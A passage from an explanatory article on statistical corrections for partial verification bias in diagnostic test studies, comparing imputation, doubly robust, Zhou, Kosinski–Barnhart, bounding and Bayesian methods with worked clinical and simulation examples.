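|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 3.5% (negative thallium scans) | 28.75 | 27.75 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |

As π approaches zero, the variance grows without limit. In the heart data, if one of the five diseased patients with a negative scan had a weight of 100 instead of 28.75, the estimated sensitivity would drop from 82 to 75 percent.

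The Begg–Greenes estimate is unstable in the same way whenever it equals the weighting estimate. An unsaturated disease model can reduce this instability by using data from better-verified patients, but the estimate then depends on how closely those patients resemble the less-verified ones.

### Multiple imputation

Imputation means filling in missing values. Multiple imputation fills them in several times, with different random values each time, so researchers can see how much the result depends on the values filled in. Donald Rubin developed the technique, and Harel and Zhou applied it to verification bias in a 2006 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*.

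They wanted to use ordinary methods for complete data, including better confidence intervals than the usual Begg–Greenes ones. Begg–Greenes also completes the table, but it fills the gaps with a single best estimate, so researchers cannot treat that table as real data. The completed table for the thallium scans has 794 diseased patients, and the textbook formula therefore gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for sensitivity. The correct figure is about 6.4.

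For the thallium scans, multiple imputation goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a plausible disease rate for each scan result. After a negative scan, the verified patients suggest a rate of 11.4 percent, but the true rate could well be 8 or 17 percent, so the computer draws a different rate each time.
2. Assign a diagnosis at random to each of the 2,217 unverified patients, using the rate for that patient's scan result.
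3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed data as if every diagnosis were real, and work out the variance of each.
4. Repeat the first three steps *m* times, and average the *m* estimates.

Harel and Zhou make the draws with an algorithm called data augmentation, which alternates between filling in the diagnoses using the current disease rates and drawing new rates from the completed table. Arifin and Yusof use a logistic regression, which makes it easy to add features such as age.

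The final variance has two parts. Let *W* be the average of the *m* variances from the third step. It measures the uncertainty that would remain if all the diagnoses were known. Let *B* be the variance of the *m* estimates around their average, which measures the uncertainty due to the missing diagnoses. Rubin's rule combines them:

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

The total variance includes the extra *B*/*m* because the average comes from a limited number of imputations. To get a confidence interval, researchers multiply the square root of the total variance by a value from the *t* distribution with (*m* − 1) × [1 + *W* ÷ ((1 + 1/*m*) × *B*)]² degrees of freedom.

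Arifin and Yusof set *m* to 85 for the heart data, following a rule of thumb that *m* should roughly equal the percentage of patients with missing data. They estimated sensitivity at 80.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 66.9 to 93.7) and specificity at 58.7 percent (54.5 to 62.9). For sensitivity, *W* makes up only about 4 percent of the total variance, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the missing diagnoses.

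The imputed sensitivity is 1.6 points below the Begg–Greenes figure, although both methods make the same assumption about who was verified. In the imputed tables, an average of 13.1 percent of patients with a negative scan are diseased, compared with 11.4 percent under Begg–Greenes. With only five cases, the true rate could be far above 11.4 percent but not far below it, because it can't be less than zero. Random draws therefore tend to average above 11.4 percent. Chance probably explains the rest of the gap, since 85 imputations still leave some random error. When Arifin and Yusof add age, the imputed sensitivity rises to 81.8 percent, and the Begg–Greenes estimate also rises.

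Harel and Zhou concluded that imputation performed much better than Begg–Greenes, but their example using the diaphanography data contained a programming error. They later reported that their code had added up columns instead of rows, so the imputation figures printed as sensitivity and specificity were predictive values. The positive predictive value in those data is about 70 percent, while the Begg–Greenes sensitivity is 29.2 percent, so the two methods appeared to disagree badly. After the correction, the imputed sensitivities range from 29.2 to 30.4 percent.

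They stood by their conclusions because, in simulations, the Begg–Greenes intervals for sensitivity missed the true value far too often. That is a good reason to distrust the intervals in small studies, but weaker evidence against the estimate itself.

De Groot and colleagues published a new comparison of the methods in *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011). According to Alonzo, they found that the methods gave similar results when the reasons for verification were simple. They recommended imputation when the reasons are complex or unknown. *Other applications*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Stef van Buuren, likewise reserves Begg–Greenes for when the reasons are known and simple.

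The advice is sound when the reasons for the missing data are complex, because imputation software can handle many features at once. It is harder to defend when the reasons are unknown, because standard imputation, like Begg–Greenes, assumes that the data are missing at random. If they are not, the imputed diagnoses will be wrong too, and repeating the draws won't reveal the error.

### Doubly robust estimation

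Alonzo and Pepe also proposed a method that uses both models but works if only one of them is right. They called it semiparametric efficient, and statisticians also call it *doubly robust*. It starts with the disease model's prediction for every patient and uses the verified patients to correct errors in those predictions.

Let ρ be the probability of disease that the model gives for a patient. The method replaces the patient's disease status with

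D* = ρ + V × (D − ρ) ÷ π

For an unverified patient, D* is simply the prediction ρ. For a verified patient, D − ρ is the prediction error, and dividing it by π makes it stand for the errors in similar patients whom nobody verified. The accuracy estimates then have the usual form:

sensitivity = Σ (T × D*) ÷ Σ D*

specificity = Σ ((1 − T) × (1 − D*)) ÷ Σ (1 − D*)

To see how the correction works, suppose that in the example of 100 patients, the disease model ignores chest pain and predicts a 52 percent probability of disease for everyone, but the verification model is right. The predictions add up to 52 diseased patients, 12 too many. Among the 40 verified patients with pain, the model predicts 20.8 cases and doctors found 24, so the model predicts 3.2 too few. Dividing by the verification rate of 0.8 gives 4 too few among all patients with pain. Among the 10 verified patients without pain,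 the model predicts 5.2 cases and doctors found 2, so it predicts 3.2 too many. Dividing by the verification rate of 0.2 gives 16 too many among all patients without pain. The corrected total is 52 + 4 − 16 = 40, the true number of diseased patients.

Now suppose instead that the disease model is right and the verification model ignores chest pain. The predictions already add up to 40. Among verified patients they are too high for some and too low for others, but the errors cancel out within each group, so there is nothing for the wrong weights to magnify. The four possible combinations are:

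| Chest pain in the disease model? | Chest pain in the verification model? | Estimated number of diseased patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| No | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | 40 |
| No | No | 52 |

The algebra behind the table is short. For patients with the same records, the average error in D* is

(true ρ − modelled ρ) × (true π ÷ modelled π − 1)

If either model is right, one of the two factors is zero and so is the product. If both are slightly wrong, the product of the two small errors is even smaller. If both are badly wrong, the product may not be small, and using two models can be worse than using one. In the example, if the statistician also swapped the two verification rates, giving 20 percent to patients with pain and 80 percent to the others, the estimate would be 52 + 16 − 4 = 64, compared with 52 from the wrong disease model alone.

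The method can also produce impossible figures. For a verified, healthy patient without chest pain, the wrong disease model predicts 52 percent, so D* is 0.52 − 0.52 ÷ 0.2, or about −2.1. Such values usually average out, but To Duc and colleagues warn that the estimated accuracy can be below 0 or above 100 percent. Their simulations also show that the bootstrap can be unreliable here. In one setting with 250 patients, the doubly robust estimates had a standard deviation of 0.057, but the bootstrap estimate of it was 0.42.

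The word "efficient" in the original name means only that the method is the most precise of those that remain valid when the disease model is wrong. If the disease model is right, an estimate based on that model alone is often more precise.

Alonzo recommends the doubly robust method for practical use because weighting and imputation each fail when their own model is wrong. This is a good argument when researchers have many recorded features and are unsure how to model them. When the test result is the only feature, the method has no advantage, and its estimate for the heart data is again 81.9 percent. The two models are also less independent than the name suggests, because researchers build both from the same records, and both omit anything doctors didn't record.

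All the methods below therefore require the data to be missing at random, and none can supply information about a group that nobody verified:

| Method | What researchers model | What has to be right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begg–Greenes, including its regression version | Disease, using verified patients | The disease model | May extrapolate to kinds of patients who were rarely verified |
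| Inverse-probability weighting | Verification, using all patients | The verification model | Unstable when some verification probabilities are small |
| Multiple imputation | Disease, with random draws to reflect uncertainty | The disease model | More computing, and estimates that can shift when there are few cases |
| Doubly robust estimation | Both disease and verification | At least one of the two models | Two models to build, and occasional impossible values |

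## When verification depends on something unrecorded

Doctors often act on impressions they don't record in the patient's file, much as a reviewer may skip an AI output that looks difficult without noting why. If such an impression is related to the disease, the data are missing not at random, and all the corrections described so far fail. Statisticians then have to assume something about the unrecorded influence or accept a range of answers.

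### A hunch that nobody wrote down

Take the table of 200 patients from the first section and multiply it by ten. Of 1,000 patients who test positive, 400 have the disease, and of 1,000 who test negative, 100 do. The true sensitivity is 80 percent and the true specificity 60 percent. Doctors verify everyone with a positive test. Among those with a negative test, they verify half of the patients who look unwell and a twentieth of the others:

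| Patients with a negative index test | Number | Diseased | Verified | Diseased among the verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look unwell | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| Look well | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 140 | 32 |

If the file showed who looked unwell, a statistician could correct each row separately and get the true total of 60 + 40 = 100 missed cases. Without that information, the statistician has only the bottom row. Its rate of 32 out of 140 implies 229 missed cases, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 64 percent and specificity of 56 percent, compared with naive estimates of 93 and 15 percent. The correction greatly improves the estimate of specificity, but it overshoots on sensitivity and lands slightly further from the truth than the naive estimate.

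The other methods do no better. Weighting also gives 229, and imputation draws diagnoses at the same rate, about 23 percent. Doubly robust estimation can't help, because both of its models leave out the same unrecorded fact.

A second hospital could have identical records if 229 of its 1,000 patients with a negative test were diseased and doctors chose 140 of the 1,000 at random for verification. They would expect to find 32 cases. The test's sensitivity would be 80 percent in the first hospital and 64 percent in the second, but no calculation on those records could tell the two hospitals apart. Someone would have to verify a random sample of the 860 unverified patients, of whom about 8 percent are diseased in the first hospital and 23 percent in the second.

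### Zhou's two ratios

In 1993 the statistician Xiao-Hua Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes method by adding two ratios that describe how strongly the disease itself affects verification. Among patients with a positive test, *k*₁ is the chance that doctors verify a diseased patient divided by the chance that they verify a healthy one, and *k*₀ is the same ratio among patients with a negative test. A ratio of 1 means that doctors had no useful hunch beyond the test result, and 2 means that they were twice as likely to verify a diseased patient as a healthy one.

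Selective verification multiplies the odds of disease among verified patients by *k*, so the correction divides by it. If doctors verified *s* diseased and *r* healthy patients with a given test result, the estimated share of diseased patients among everyone with that result is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × *r*)

The rest of the calculation is the same as in Begg–Greenes. Among patients with a negative test at the first hospital, doctors verified 32 percent of the diseased and 12 percent of the healthy, so *k*₀ is 2.67. The formula gives 32 ÷ (32 + 2.67 × 108), or 10 percent, which is the true rate.

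In practice nobody knows the ratios. As Arifin and Yusof explain, researchers therefore choose a range for each and report the lowest and highest results. For the thallium heart scans, letting both ratios vary between one half and 2 gives these results at the corners of the range, with Begg–Greenes in the middle:

| *k*₁ (positive scans) | *k*₀ (negative scans) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
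| ½ | ½ | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| ½ | 2 | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 2 | ½ | 62.0% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 54.3% |

Alonzo writes that Zhou's method reduces to Begg–Greenes whenever the two ratios are equal. The first and last rows show that it does so only when both ratios are 1.

Medical knowledge can narrow the range. Cardiologists' hunches are probably better than chance, so ratios below 1 seem unlikely for the heart scans. If both ratios are between 1 and 2, sensitivity is between 74.5 and 89.5 percent and specificity is between 52.8 and 60.6 percent. In other studies the ratios could well be below 1. In *Adjusting for Non-Ignorable Verification Bias in Clinical Studies for Alzheimer's Disease*, Zhou and Castelluccio (2003) worry that people who refuse a dementia examination may be the ones who have dementia.

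### Three linked regressions

In 2003, Kosinski and Barnhart proposed estimating how disease status affects verification instead of assuming a value for that effect. Their model has three logistic regressions. The first gives the probability that a patient has the disease, the second gives the probability of a positive test given disease status, and the third gives the probability of verification given both the test result and disease status. Each can also include recorded features such as age. The second regression gives sensitivity and specificity directly.

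The difficulty is that all three regressions use the disease status, which is unknown for most patients. Kosinski and Barnhart deal with this by the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model:

1. Enter each unverified patient twice, once as diseased and once as healthy, with weights that add up to 1.
2. Fit the three regressions to the verified patients and the weighted copies.
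3. Use the fitted regressions to work out how probable the disease is in each unverified patient, given the test result and the fact that nobody verified it. This becomes the new weight of the diseased copy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results barely change.

Arifin and Yusof applied this to the heart scans. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
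|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% (68.1–93.1) | 59.2% (55.4–62.4) | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Kosinski–Barnhart | 71.2% (62.2–80.1) | 64.4% (55.7–73.1) | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| Kosinski–Barnhart with age | 71.3% (51.2–89.2) | 64.6% (54.7–81.6) | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The data do not support reading the drop from 81.9 to 71.2 percent as the bias that remains when researchers wrongly assume data are missing at random. Without age, the study has six counts (diseased, healthy and unverified patients for each scan result), which supply five independent numbers because their total is fixed. The model has six unknowns: one for how common the disease is, two for the accuracy of the scan, and three for verification. Infinitely many combinations of values for the unknowns therefore fit the counts perfectly.

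Each point on this line of answers corresponds to a different ratio between the odds of verification for diseased patients and the odds for healthy patients with the same scan result. If the odds are equal, sensitivity is 81.9 percent and specificity 59.2 percent, which are the Begg–Greenes figures. If the odds are three times as high for diseased patients, sensitivity is 88.2 percent and specificity 54.5 percent. The published result, with sensitivity of 71.2 percent and specificity of 64.4 percent, corresponds to odds about 0.29 times as high. All three answers reproduce the six counts exactly, and the answer the algorithm reaches depends on where it starts. This probably also explains why the model's interval for sensitivity is narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval, even though the model assumes less.

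The published answer also implies that, among patients with a positive scan, the cardiologists sent 21 percent of those with disease for angiography and 47 percent of those without it. That would be odd, though it could happen if the sickest patients were too frail for the procedure. Without evidence of that, the Begg–Greenes figure seems more believable here.

### What recorded features add

Alonzo notes that the Kosinski–Barnhart approach requires recorded features or several tests. Splitting patients into two age groups doubles the number of counts, which gives ten independent numbers once the size of each group is fixed. If age, scan result and disease don't interact in the regressions, there are nine unknowns, and the data can in principle single out one answer. That answer depends on the assumption of no interaction, which means, for example, that disease changes the odds of verification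 by the same factor in older and younger patients. Even with this assumption, the estimates from the heart data are very uncertain. The interval for sensitivity includes the Begg–Greenes figure, and the interval for the negative predictive value runs from 9 to 93 percent.

Data missing at random are a special case of this model, in which the disease has no effect in the third regression. Alonzo says researchers can therefore test whether data are missing at random by checking whether that effect differs from zero. The test is valid only if the rest of the model is correct.

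Zhou and Castelluccio's study of dementia screening shows how much an estimate of a test's accuracy can depend on the model. The study covers people aged 75 or older in Indianapolis and in Ibadan, Nigeria. In Indianapolis, a new screening test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 under the usual missing-at-random assumption, but 0.69 in a model that let dementia affect verification. Zhou and Castelluccio judged that the second model fitted the data well, but they acknowledged that its estimate of dementia's effect on verification comes from an assumption about the model's form that nobody can check.

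The estimates imply that people with dementia had about one-seventeenth the odds of verification that people without it had. Doctors examined 37 of the 324 people in Indianapolis who did best on both screening tests, and found no dementia in them. The printed coefficients nevertheless imply that roughly 35 to 40 of the 324 had it. Fewer people in this group were verified than the model predicts for a group without dementia, and the model attributes the shortfall to dementia among those who weren't examined. A different formula for combining the two screening results could remove the shortfall, and the model would then no longer infer these cases.

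The EM algorithm can also settle on a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. To guard against this, Zhou and Castelluccio fixed the effect of dementia at a series of values, ran EM at each and kept the best fit. After the change of model, they still found no significant difference in accuracy between the two screening tests. They also regretted that their records didn't separate people who were never selected for examination from those who refused or were too frail. The first group was unexamined by study design, so it needed no special model.

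More recent work tries to make the assumptions easier to check. Hu, Yu and Li (2024), in *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status*, model the disease only among verified patients, where researchers can compare the model with real diagnoses. A second model gives the chance of verification. It assumes that the log-odds of verification follow a straight line as the test result rises, with parallel lines for diseased and healthy patients. Combining the two groups produces a curve, which researchers can observe because they know who was verified, and they can estimate the distance between the lines from its shape. But if the lines themselves are bent, researchers using this method can mistake that for an effect of the disease on verification.

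Hu and colleagues applied the method to 15,564 Americans aged 65 to 70 who had taken the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. The reference standard for Alzheimer's disease was an autopsy, but 89.8 percent of them had not had one. The naive area under the curve was 0.614, and a method that assumed data were missing at random gave 0.584. The new method gave 0.791, with a confidence interval of 0.779 to 0.803, and both models passed their checks of fit. The direction of the change is credible because healthy people in their sixties are mostly still alive and so have not had autopsies. The narrow interval is less credible because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. An older weighting method gave 0.744 with an interval from −1.289 to 2.778, which extends well beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

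*Improving estimation of the volume under the ROC surface* (To, Adimari and Chiogna, 2019) warns that when researchers model the disease in everyone, estimates of how the disease affects verification are often badly biased, even in large samples. It suggests using an *instrumental variable*, a recorded feature that is related to the disease but does not itself influence verification. A blood result that arrives after the doctor has decided on a biopsy might qualify. The doctor could not have used it, so if patients with high values were verified more often, the doctor must have noticed something else that goes with the disease. This is better evidence than the bend in a curve, but Hu and colleagues point out that it may not be clear how to find such a feature.

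### Bounds and the test ignorance region

Researchers can also avoid assumptions about verification altogether by asking what the unverified patients could possibly have had. For the heart scans, sensitivity is lowest if all 996 unverified patients with a positive scan were healthy and all 1,221 with a negative scan were diseased. It is highest if the reverse is true. The same two extremes give the bounds for specificity:

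| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 195 ÷ (195 + 5 + 1,221) = 13.7% | (195 + 996) ÷ (195 + 996 + 5) = 99.6% |
| Specificity | 39 ÷ (39 + 232 + 996) = 3.1% | (39 + 1,221) ÷ (39 + 1,221 + 232) = 84.5% |

Taken separately, these ranges exclude almost nothing. Kosinski and Barnhart's second paper of 2003, *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, rules out more by considering sensitivity and specificity together. It defines the *test ignorance region* as all the pairs of values that are consistent with the observed data. Researchers draw the region by varying the number of diseased patients among the unverified positives and among the unverified negatives, and plotting the pair that results from every possible combination.

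The region is smaller than the rectangle formed by the two ranges, because each unverified patient affects both measures. For the heart scans, the naive sensitivity of 97.5 percent and specificity of 14.4 percent each lie within their own range, but they can't both be true. If the sensitivity were 97.5 percent, nearly all the 1,221 unverified patients with a negative scan would have to be healthy, which would make the specificity at least 50.6 percent. Alonzo finds that the naive pair for stress echocardiography is also outside its region. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend checking whether the naive pair falls outside the region and, if it does, not treating the missing results as accidental. Researchers can't use this check to choose between the Begg–Greenes and Kosinski–Barnhart corrections, since both give answers inside the region.

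### A kidney study that reports both

*Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy for Acute Tubular Necrosis* (Imam, Shabaneh and colleagues, 2026) reports a corrected figure and bounds side by side. The study, from Jerusalem, evaluates a radioactive tracer scan of transplanted kidneys that are working poorly. The main causes of poor function are acute tubular necrosis, which is damage to the kidney's tubules and needs supportive care, and rejection by the immune system, which needs stronger immunosuppression. A biopsy distinguishes them, but doctors took one in only 25 of the 42 transplants.

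As a third approach, Imam and colleagues applied a composite reference standard to all 42. Where there was no biopsy, they counted a transplant as having tubular necrosis if the patient needed dialysis in the first week, had no rejection and recovered kidney function by day 90.

| | Naive | Begg–Greenes | Bounds | Composite standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for tubular necrosis | 93.3% | 94.9% | 77.8–96.6% | 95.5% |
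| Specificity for tubular necrosis | 70.0% | 63.8% | 29.2–76.9% | 50.0% |
| Sensitivity for rejection | 50.0% | 36.1% | 13.0–50.0% | 50.0% |

The bounds for sensitivity are fairly narrow because all but three of the transplants without a tubular-necrosis pattern on the scan were biopsied, so the scan could have missed at most three cases beyond those counted. The range for specificity is much wider because all 14 unverified scans with the pattern could be false alarms. Imam and colleagues conclude that the naive specificity of 70 percent is at the upper end of what is plausible. Their correction and composite standard support this, although the bounds allow a somewhat higher value.

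Their conclusion that sensitivity for rejection is closer to one third after correction is more doubtful. The Begg–Greenes correction gives that figure by assuming that rejection was as common in the 17 transplants without a biopsy as in the biopsied ones with similar scans, which implies about 2.3 undiscovered cases. But none of the 17 patients was treated for rejection within 90 days. Doctors presumably took biopsies where they suspected rejection, and the correction leaves out that judgement. The 50 percent from the composite standard is therefore probably nearer the truth for these patients, even though it is also the uncorrected figure.

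The bounds allow for unrecorded influences on who had a biopsy, but not for chance. The lower bound of 77.8 percent for tubular necrosis is 14 out of 18, and another 18 patients could easily give a different result. The Begg–Greenes interval of 83.3 to 100 percent does allow for chance, but it assumes that only the scan result affected the decision to take a biopsy.

### Prior beliefs as a source of information

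Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution for each unknown, called a prior, and update it with the data. Buzoianu and Kadane (2007) developed a Bayesian version of the three-regression model in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic test evaluation*, and others have put priors on Zhou's ratios. Arifin and Yusof say that such methods overcome the problem of too many unknowns. The methods do produce an answer, but the prior supplies the information that the data lack.

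In a simple case, doctors verify only the patients who test positive. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Hajivandi and colleagues that makes up for the missing results with a prior on how common the disease is. In the original table of 200 patients, 40 of the 100 with a positive test were diseased. If 25 percent of all patients have the disease, 50 are diseased, so the test missed 10 and its sensitivity is 80 percent. If the prior ranges from 20 to 30 percent, the test missed between 0 and 20 cases, and its sensitivity is between 67 and 100 percent.

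More patients with the same kind of gap wouldn't narrow that range much. In the heart data, every value for the effect of disease on verification fits equally well, so its final distribution largely repeats the prior. Relying on the prior is acceptable if it comes from an outside source, such as an earlier study that verified everyone. It is harder to justify in the method by Martinez and colleagues, which according to Alonzo bases its priors for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates. These priors pull the results back towards the assumption the method is supposed to relax.

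### Choosing between a range and a single figure

Wide bounds can be enough for a decision. In the Jerusalem study, the scan detected at most half of the rejections among the 42 transplants, whatever the missing biopsies would have shown. That supports the advice not to delay a biopsy because a scan shows no sign of rejection. However, six proven cases are too few to establish the scan's sensitivity in future patients.

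Bounds can also show the direction of an error. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) applies them to a different problem, a reference test that makes mistakes. Assuming an even less sensitive reference test extends the range for sensitivity only downwards, so the ordinary calculation still overstates sensitivity. Bounds are also easy to compute. By contrast, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) found 51 statistical methods for studies with unverified patients but limited clinical use of them, perhaps because they are complex.

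For the heart scans, however, a sensitivity range of 13.7 to 99.6 percent is too wide to be useful to a cardiologist. The lower end requires every unverified patient with a negative scan to have coronary disease, although only 11 percent of verified patients with negative scans did. That is implausible, and a method that treats it like any other possibility ignores what doctors know. A model can use that knowledge to produce a figure that doctors can act on. But the figure and its confidence interval look the same whether the model's assumptions are based on evidence or chosen for convenience.

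Zhou's ratios are often the better compromise, because they express the assumption in terms a doctor can dispute. Researchers can also calculate how large a ratio would change the decision. Suppose a hospital would rely on a normal heart scan only if sensitivity were at least 90 percent. If the ratio for positive scans is 1, the ratio for negative scans would have to be about 2.1 to reach that threshold. The cardiologists who chose those 44 patients for angiography could then say whether their hunches were accurate enough to produce that ratio.

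## Simulations in which the truth is known

Researchers can check whether a correction gives the right answer by simulating patients whose disease status they know. A clinical study doesn't allow this check, because nobody knows the diagnoses of the unverified patients. In a simulation, researchers generate a disease status and a test result for everyone, hide some of the disease statuses according to a chosen rule, apply the correction to what remains and compare the estimate with the truth. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, because a single estimate could be close to the truth by chance.

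Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and the standard error measures how much the estimates vary from run to run. Coverage is the share of runs in which the confidence interval contains the truth, which should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval. The results apply only to the rule the researchers used to hide diagnoses. In many of these simulations the rule depends only on the test result, so the data are missing at random and the corrections should work well.

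### One missed case more or less

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) begins with a made-up screening study of 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. The naive sensitivity is 91 percent and the naive specificity is 58 percent. After the Begg–Greenes correction, sensitivity is 57 percent and specificity is 91 percent.

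The 5 cancers after a normal scan are the study's verified false negatives, meaning diseased patients whom the index test missed. Cronin and Vickers vary that number and leave everything else alone:

| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies | Implied cancers among all 400 normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
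| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Each cancer counts as ten because the 40 patients represent 400. Chance alone could produce much of this range. The 95 percent confidence interval for 5 out of 40 runs from 4 to 27 percent, which corresponds to a corrected sensitivity from about 80 down to 38 percent. Specificity stays between 91 and 92 percent across the whole table.

Cronin and Vickers argue that no robust method should give such different answers when one patient in 500 changes status. This criticism is a little harsh, because 40 biopsies provide very little information about how many cancers the scan missed. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so a study that expects to find 5 missed cancers has a relative error of about 45 percent in that count. The error falls to 20 percent with 25 missed cancers and 10 percent with 100. To find 25 in this example, doctors would have to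 biopsy about 200 of the 400 patients with normal scans.

### Five thousand simulated patients

The main simulation has 5,000 patients, 10 percent of them diseased, and a test with a numerical result. The test's true area under the ROC curve is 0.750. Cronin and Vickers divided the patients into tenths by test result and made verification more likely in each higher tenth. When they verified 10 percent of patients overall, the chance of verification rose from 0.6 percent in the lowest tenth to 34 percent in the highest. They then applied the Begg–Greenes correction, treating the tenths as grades of test result, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times.

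The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, in which they changed who was verified:

| Share verified | Who was verified | Runs with no false negative found in the lowest fifth | Mean corrected area | Middle 95% of results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | – | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly high results | 83% | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | Mostly high results | 41% | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
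| 60% | Mostly high results | 1% | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Nearly even | 25% | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost no low results | 98% | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

With 10 percent of patients verified, the correction is right on average, but a single study could make the test look anywhere from barely better than chance to very good. Cronin and Vickers compare this precision to that of a fully verified study of only 100 patients. The corrected values varied less for tests with a higher true area. In five trial runs, they ranged from 0.827 to 0.920 when the true area was 0.9, and from 0.284 to 0.754 when it was 0.6.

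The area depends on where the false negatives fall as well as how many there are. In five runs that Cronin and Vickers print in detail, the run with the most false negatives below the median test result (four) gave the highest area, 0.852. A run with two gave the lowest, 0.550, and a run with none gave 0.812. The lowest tenth of test results contains 500 people, of whom about 6 have the disease and about 3 are verified. If one of the 6 is among the 3, the correction infers about 167 diseased people in that tenth. A false negative near the middle of the range is counted only about 24 times.

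The second experiment separates the number of verified patients from the number of missed cases found. Verifying 500 patients almost evenly across the range gave a coverage of 93 percent. Verifying 3,000 patients, nearly all with middling or high results, gave 67 percent, because those studies almost never found a missed case among the lowest results. The low coverage in that last row is partly due to a lack of overlap, since the chance of verification in the three lowest tenths was at most 0.1 percent. This probably also explains why the average is off, at 0.728. Even so, the comparison strongly supports doing some of the biopsies on patients with clearly negative tests.

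### Why the intervals are too narrow

A wide interval would at least show readers that an estimate is unstable. Cronin and Vickers calculated their intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws patients from the study's data. If the study found no false negatives, no redrawn sample can contain one. If it found only one, every redrawn false negative has that patient's test result, although other missed cases would have had different results. The usual Begg–Greenes formula does not solve this problem because it relies on large counts.

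Cronin and Vickers found a published example in a 2004 study of HPV tests on self-collected vaginal swabs. Of 435 women, 122 had a colposcopy, and none of those 122 who had tested negative for HPV had the disease. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent, without a confidence interval. They calculated that one missed case would have reduced it to 70 percent. A count of zero is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an expected count of about three, and three missed cases would have reduced the sensitivity to about 44 percent. They found similar fragility in a study of a blood test for prostate cancer.

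A more recent example has the same weakness. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) covers programs that search health records for patients with a given disease. In its illustration, a program labels 100 patients positive and 1,000 negative, and reviewers read the full charts of 50 from each group. They find 49 true cases among the positives and 3 among the negatives. Sensitivity is 94.2 percent before correction and 62.0 percent after.

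The correction is clearly needed, but the printed confidence interval of 55.3 to 68.3 percent is not believable, because it is narrower than it would be if reviewers had read all 1,100 charts. Bhasin and colleagues also give an interval for the negative predictive value, 83.8 to 97.9 percent, which by itself allows for 21 to 162 missed cases and so a sensitivity between about 38 and 82 percent. Their simulation doesn't reveal the problem because they calculated only the expected bias for each setting, without random variation. It does show that the naive sensitivity becomes more misleading as the disease becomes rarer.

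By contrast, Cronin and Vickers found a stable estimate in the 2002 study of 14,273 heart scans. Doctors verified only 97 of the 6,745 patients with normal scans, and 32 of them had coronary disease. If doctors had found 25 or 40 instead, the corrected sensitivity would have been 68 or 62 percent, close to the reported 65. The estimate could still be wrong, because a third of those 97 patients were diseased, which suggests that doctors chose them for other worrying signs, as in the stress echocardiography study.

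### A test of scaled resampling

In their 2025 paper, Arifin and Yusof try to improve on the inverse probability bootstrap, which they had adapted to this problem in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*. The older method draws verified patients at random, with replacement, and each patient's chance of being drawn is proportional to their inverse-probability weight. The sample is only as large as the number of verified patients.

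*Scaled* resampling draws as many patients as the whole study contained. A *balanced* version also draws extra diseased patients until they make up half of the sample. The balancing keeps sensitivity and specificity valid but not the predictive values. Both versions average the results over 1,000 samples.

Arifin and Yusof tested the methods with true sensitivities of 30, 60 and 90 percent, specificities of 60 and 90 percent, disease in 10 or 40 percent of patients, and studies of 200 or 1,000 patients. They generated 500 data sets for each combination. These are the results for sensitivity with 200 patients, 10 percent diseased, a true sensitivity of 60 percent and a true specificity of 90 percent:

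| Method | Average sensitivity | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone verified | 60.0% | 11.5 |
| Naive | 73.8% | 11.9 |
| Begg–Greenes or weighting | 59.8% | 14.3 |
| Multiple imputation | 56.8% | 13.4 |
| Inverse probability bootstrap | 59.9% | 21.4 |
| Scaled resampling | 60.0% | 17.8 |
| Balanced scaled resampling | 59.8% | 15.2 |

The new methods clearly outperform the older bootstrap. Arifin and Yusof also call them comparable to the established corrections. The new methods do have comparable bias, but their standard errors here are larger than those of Begg–Greenes.

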